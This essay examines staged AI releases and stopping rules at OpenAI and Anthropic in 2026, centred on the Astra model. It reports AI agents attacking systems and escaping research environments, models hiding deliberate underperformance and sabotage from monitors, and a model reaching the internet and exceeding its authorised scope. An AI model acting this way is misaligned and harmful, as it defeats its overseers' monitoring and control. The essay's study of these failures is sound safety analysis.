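OpenAI wrote its main stopping rule for Astra long before the model existed. Its Preparedness Framework dates from December 2023 and defines a "Critical" level of cyber capability, which includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out this level for Astra. OpenAI paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security controls. The framework required safeguards before development continued at full speed, according to Axios' *OpenAI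 slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

This is a good trigger because it applies when the developer cannot rule out the dangerous capability, before anyone has proved that the model has it. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September.

OpenAI relied on tests and simulation for prior evidence. Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, in a test modelled on the Hugging Face attack, Sol targeted the surrounding security infrastructure in 56 per cent of runs and Astra never did.

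These results justify more confidence in Astra than in Sol, but how much more is uncertain. A behaviour that appeared in none of 54,000 independent tasks could still occur once in every 18,000. Transformer notes that Astra is remarkably aware of being evaluated, so it may be behaving well in order to pass. OpenAI also found that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. When researchers told it to evade monitoring, it could hide deliberate underperformance and sometimes sabotage. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests that used such instructions. Even so, they reduce the credit an assessor should give for each clean task.

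Astra's release began on 3 September with a limited set of organisations. Paying ChatGPT customers and developers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A stage of a few days could easily end before OpenAI learned of a failure that occurred during it. Fortune (2026) reports that in July the company did not know about the Hugging Face attack until a week after it occurred. OpenAI has since added live monitoring whenever outside users run Astra with tools, which should shorten the delay for failures that the monitor detects.

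Restricting the most dangerous capabilities was more useful than the short head start. OpenAI gave advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers first and planned to give them to a wider group of defenders later. This limits the damage even if the general release moves quickly. It also creates two separate records of operating experience. Ordinary customers' sessions provide little evidence about Astra with its cyber restrictions relaxed, and the testers' sessions come only from people OpenAI chose.

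### The pauses of 2026

Most of the year's other decisions to stop were improvised after something had gone wrong. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI shut down a service used for training on 20 July, when it discovered that agents had compromised its research systems. OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks. It acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed an approach that went beyond its existing framework. The table compares these decisions with Anthropic's.

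| Decision | What prompted it | Set in advance? | Condition for continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic freezes changes to its training exercises for about a month, from April | Flaws appeared faster than staff could deal with them | No | Staff certify each repaired exercise again |
| OpenAI pauses training of its latest models for two weeks | Hugging Face attack | No | Better isolation and wider monitoring; the largest run waits until 28 August |
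| Anthropic pauses outside cyber evaluations and riskier training exercises | Break-ins found in July | No | New practices for outside partners; live monitoring of exercises |
| OpenAI pauses some Astra work on 7 August | Possible Critical cyber capability | Yes | The work meets stricter security controls |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models for 11 days in September | A research model gained limited internet access | No | Security tests, repairs and better shutdown systems |

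Some improvising was unavoidable, since nobody had planned for hundreds of agents attacking another company. But several triggers would have been easy to write down beforehand, such as an agent reaching the internet from a supposedly sealed environment. Even with those triggers, a plan that begins with public release would not have covered these events, because the model that drove the Hugging Face attack was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

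OpenAI's most precise stopping rule applies to individual activities. If a monitor finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. Unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, and a rule for a whole release could do the same.

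In September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. If the report is right, the internal stage worked as it should, exposing the problem before the public had the model. It is less clear how much of the decision followed a rule, because OpenAI promises to slow or stop whenever proceeding would pose an "unacceptable safety risk", which leaves the company to judge each case.

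### How a staged release goes wrong

Stages are often too short to reveal rare failures. A failure that occurs once in a million tasks will probably not appear in a stage of 100,000 tasks, but should appear about ten times if the next stage has ten million. The individual tasks can also be too short. OpenAI found that its earlier models stopped when they reached the limits of their test environment, whereas a new model built for long tasks often kept trying and looked for ways to act outside it. A large record of short tasks would give little warning of this behavior.

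A stage without incidents can also mislead when its users differ from the next group. Trusted partners who defend software have little reason to attack a model's safeguards, so their record is almost no evidence about misuse by the public. Employees know the model's limits and can report odd behaviour to the people who built it, while most customers can't. The developer can recruit a first group that resembles the next one, but that means accepting more risk at the start. Or it can admit one new kind of user at a time and count the experience with each kind separately.

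Commercial pressure is greatest when a developer has to stop or decide whether to resume. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers, and says that stronger security has caused "great cost and delays" to research. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) predicts that customers will wait longer for new agents. Written conditions for resuming offer some protection against this pressure. When Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in the spring, it set strict criteria that each team had to meet before returning to its old work.

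The conditions protect more if someone outside the company checks them. During its September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI chose a demanding test, but after repairing the flaws it decided for itself that it had passed, and it resumed training on 1 October.

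Three weeks later METR and Redwood Research, another outside evaluator, published a separate pilot review. They had found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). An assessor who had given full credit for clean tasks under that monitoring would now have to reduce that credit.

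Finally, a developer may release a successor before there has been enough time to find serious failures in the current model's record. Between the break-in by an early Opus 4.6 in January and the discovery of that break-in in August, Anthropic released Opus 4.6 and introduced Mythos Preview. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra about a month after GPT-6 Astra. A developer that introduces a model every two months and sometimes takes seven months to find a serious failure will repeatedly rely on records that nobody has finished checking. It can release less often, or search old transcripts faster and more thoroughly. Improving the search loses fewer sales than delaying releases, but it helps only with failures that leave a trace in the transcripts.
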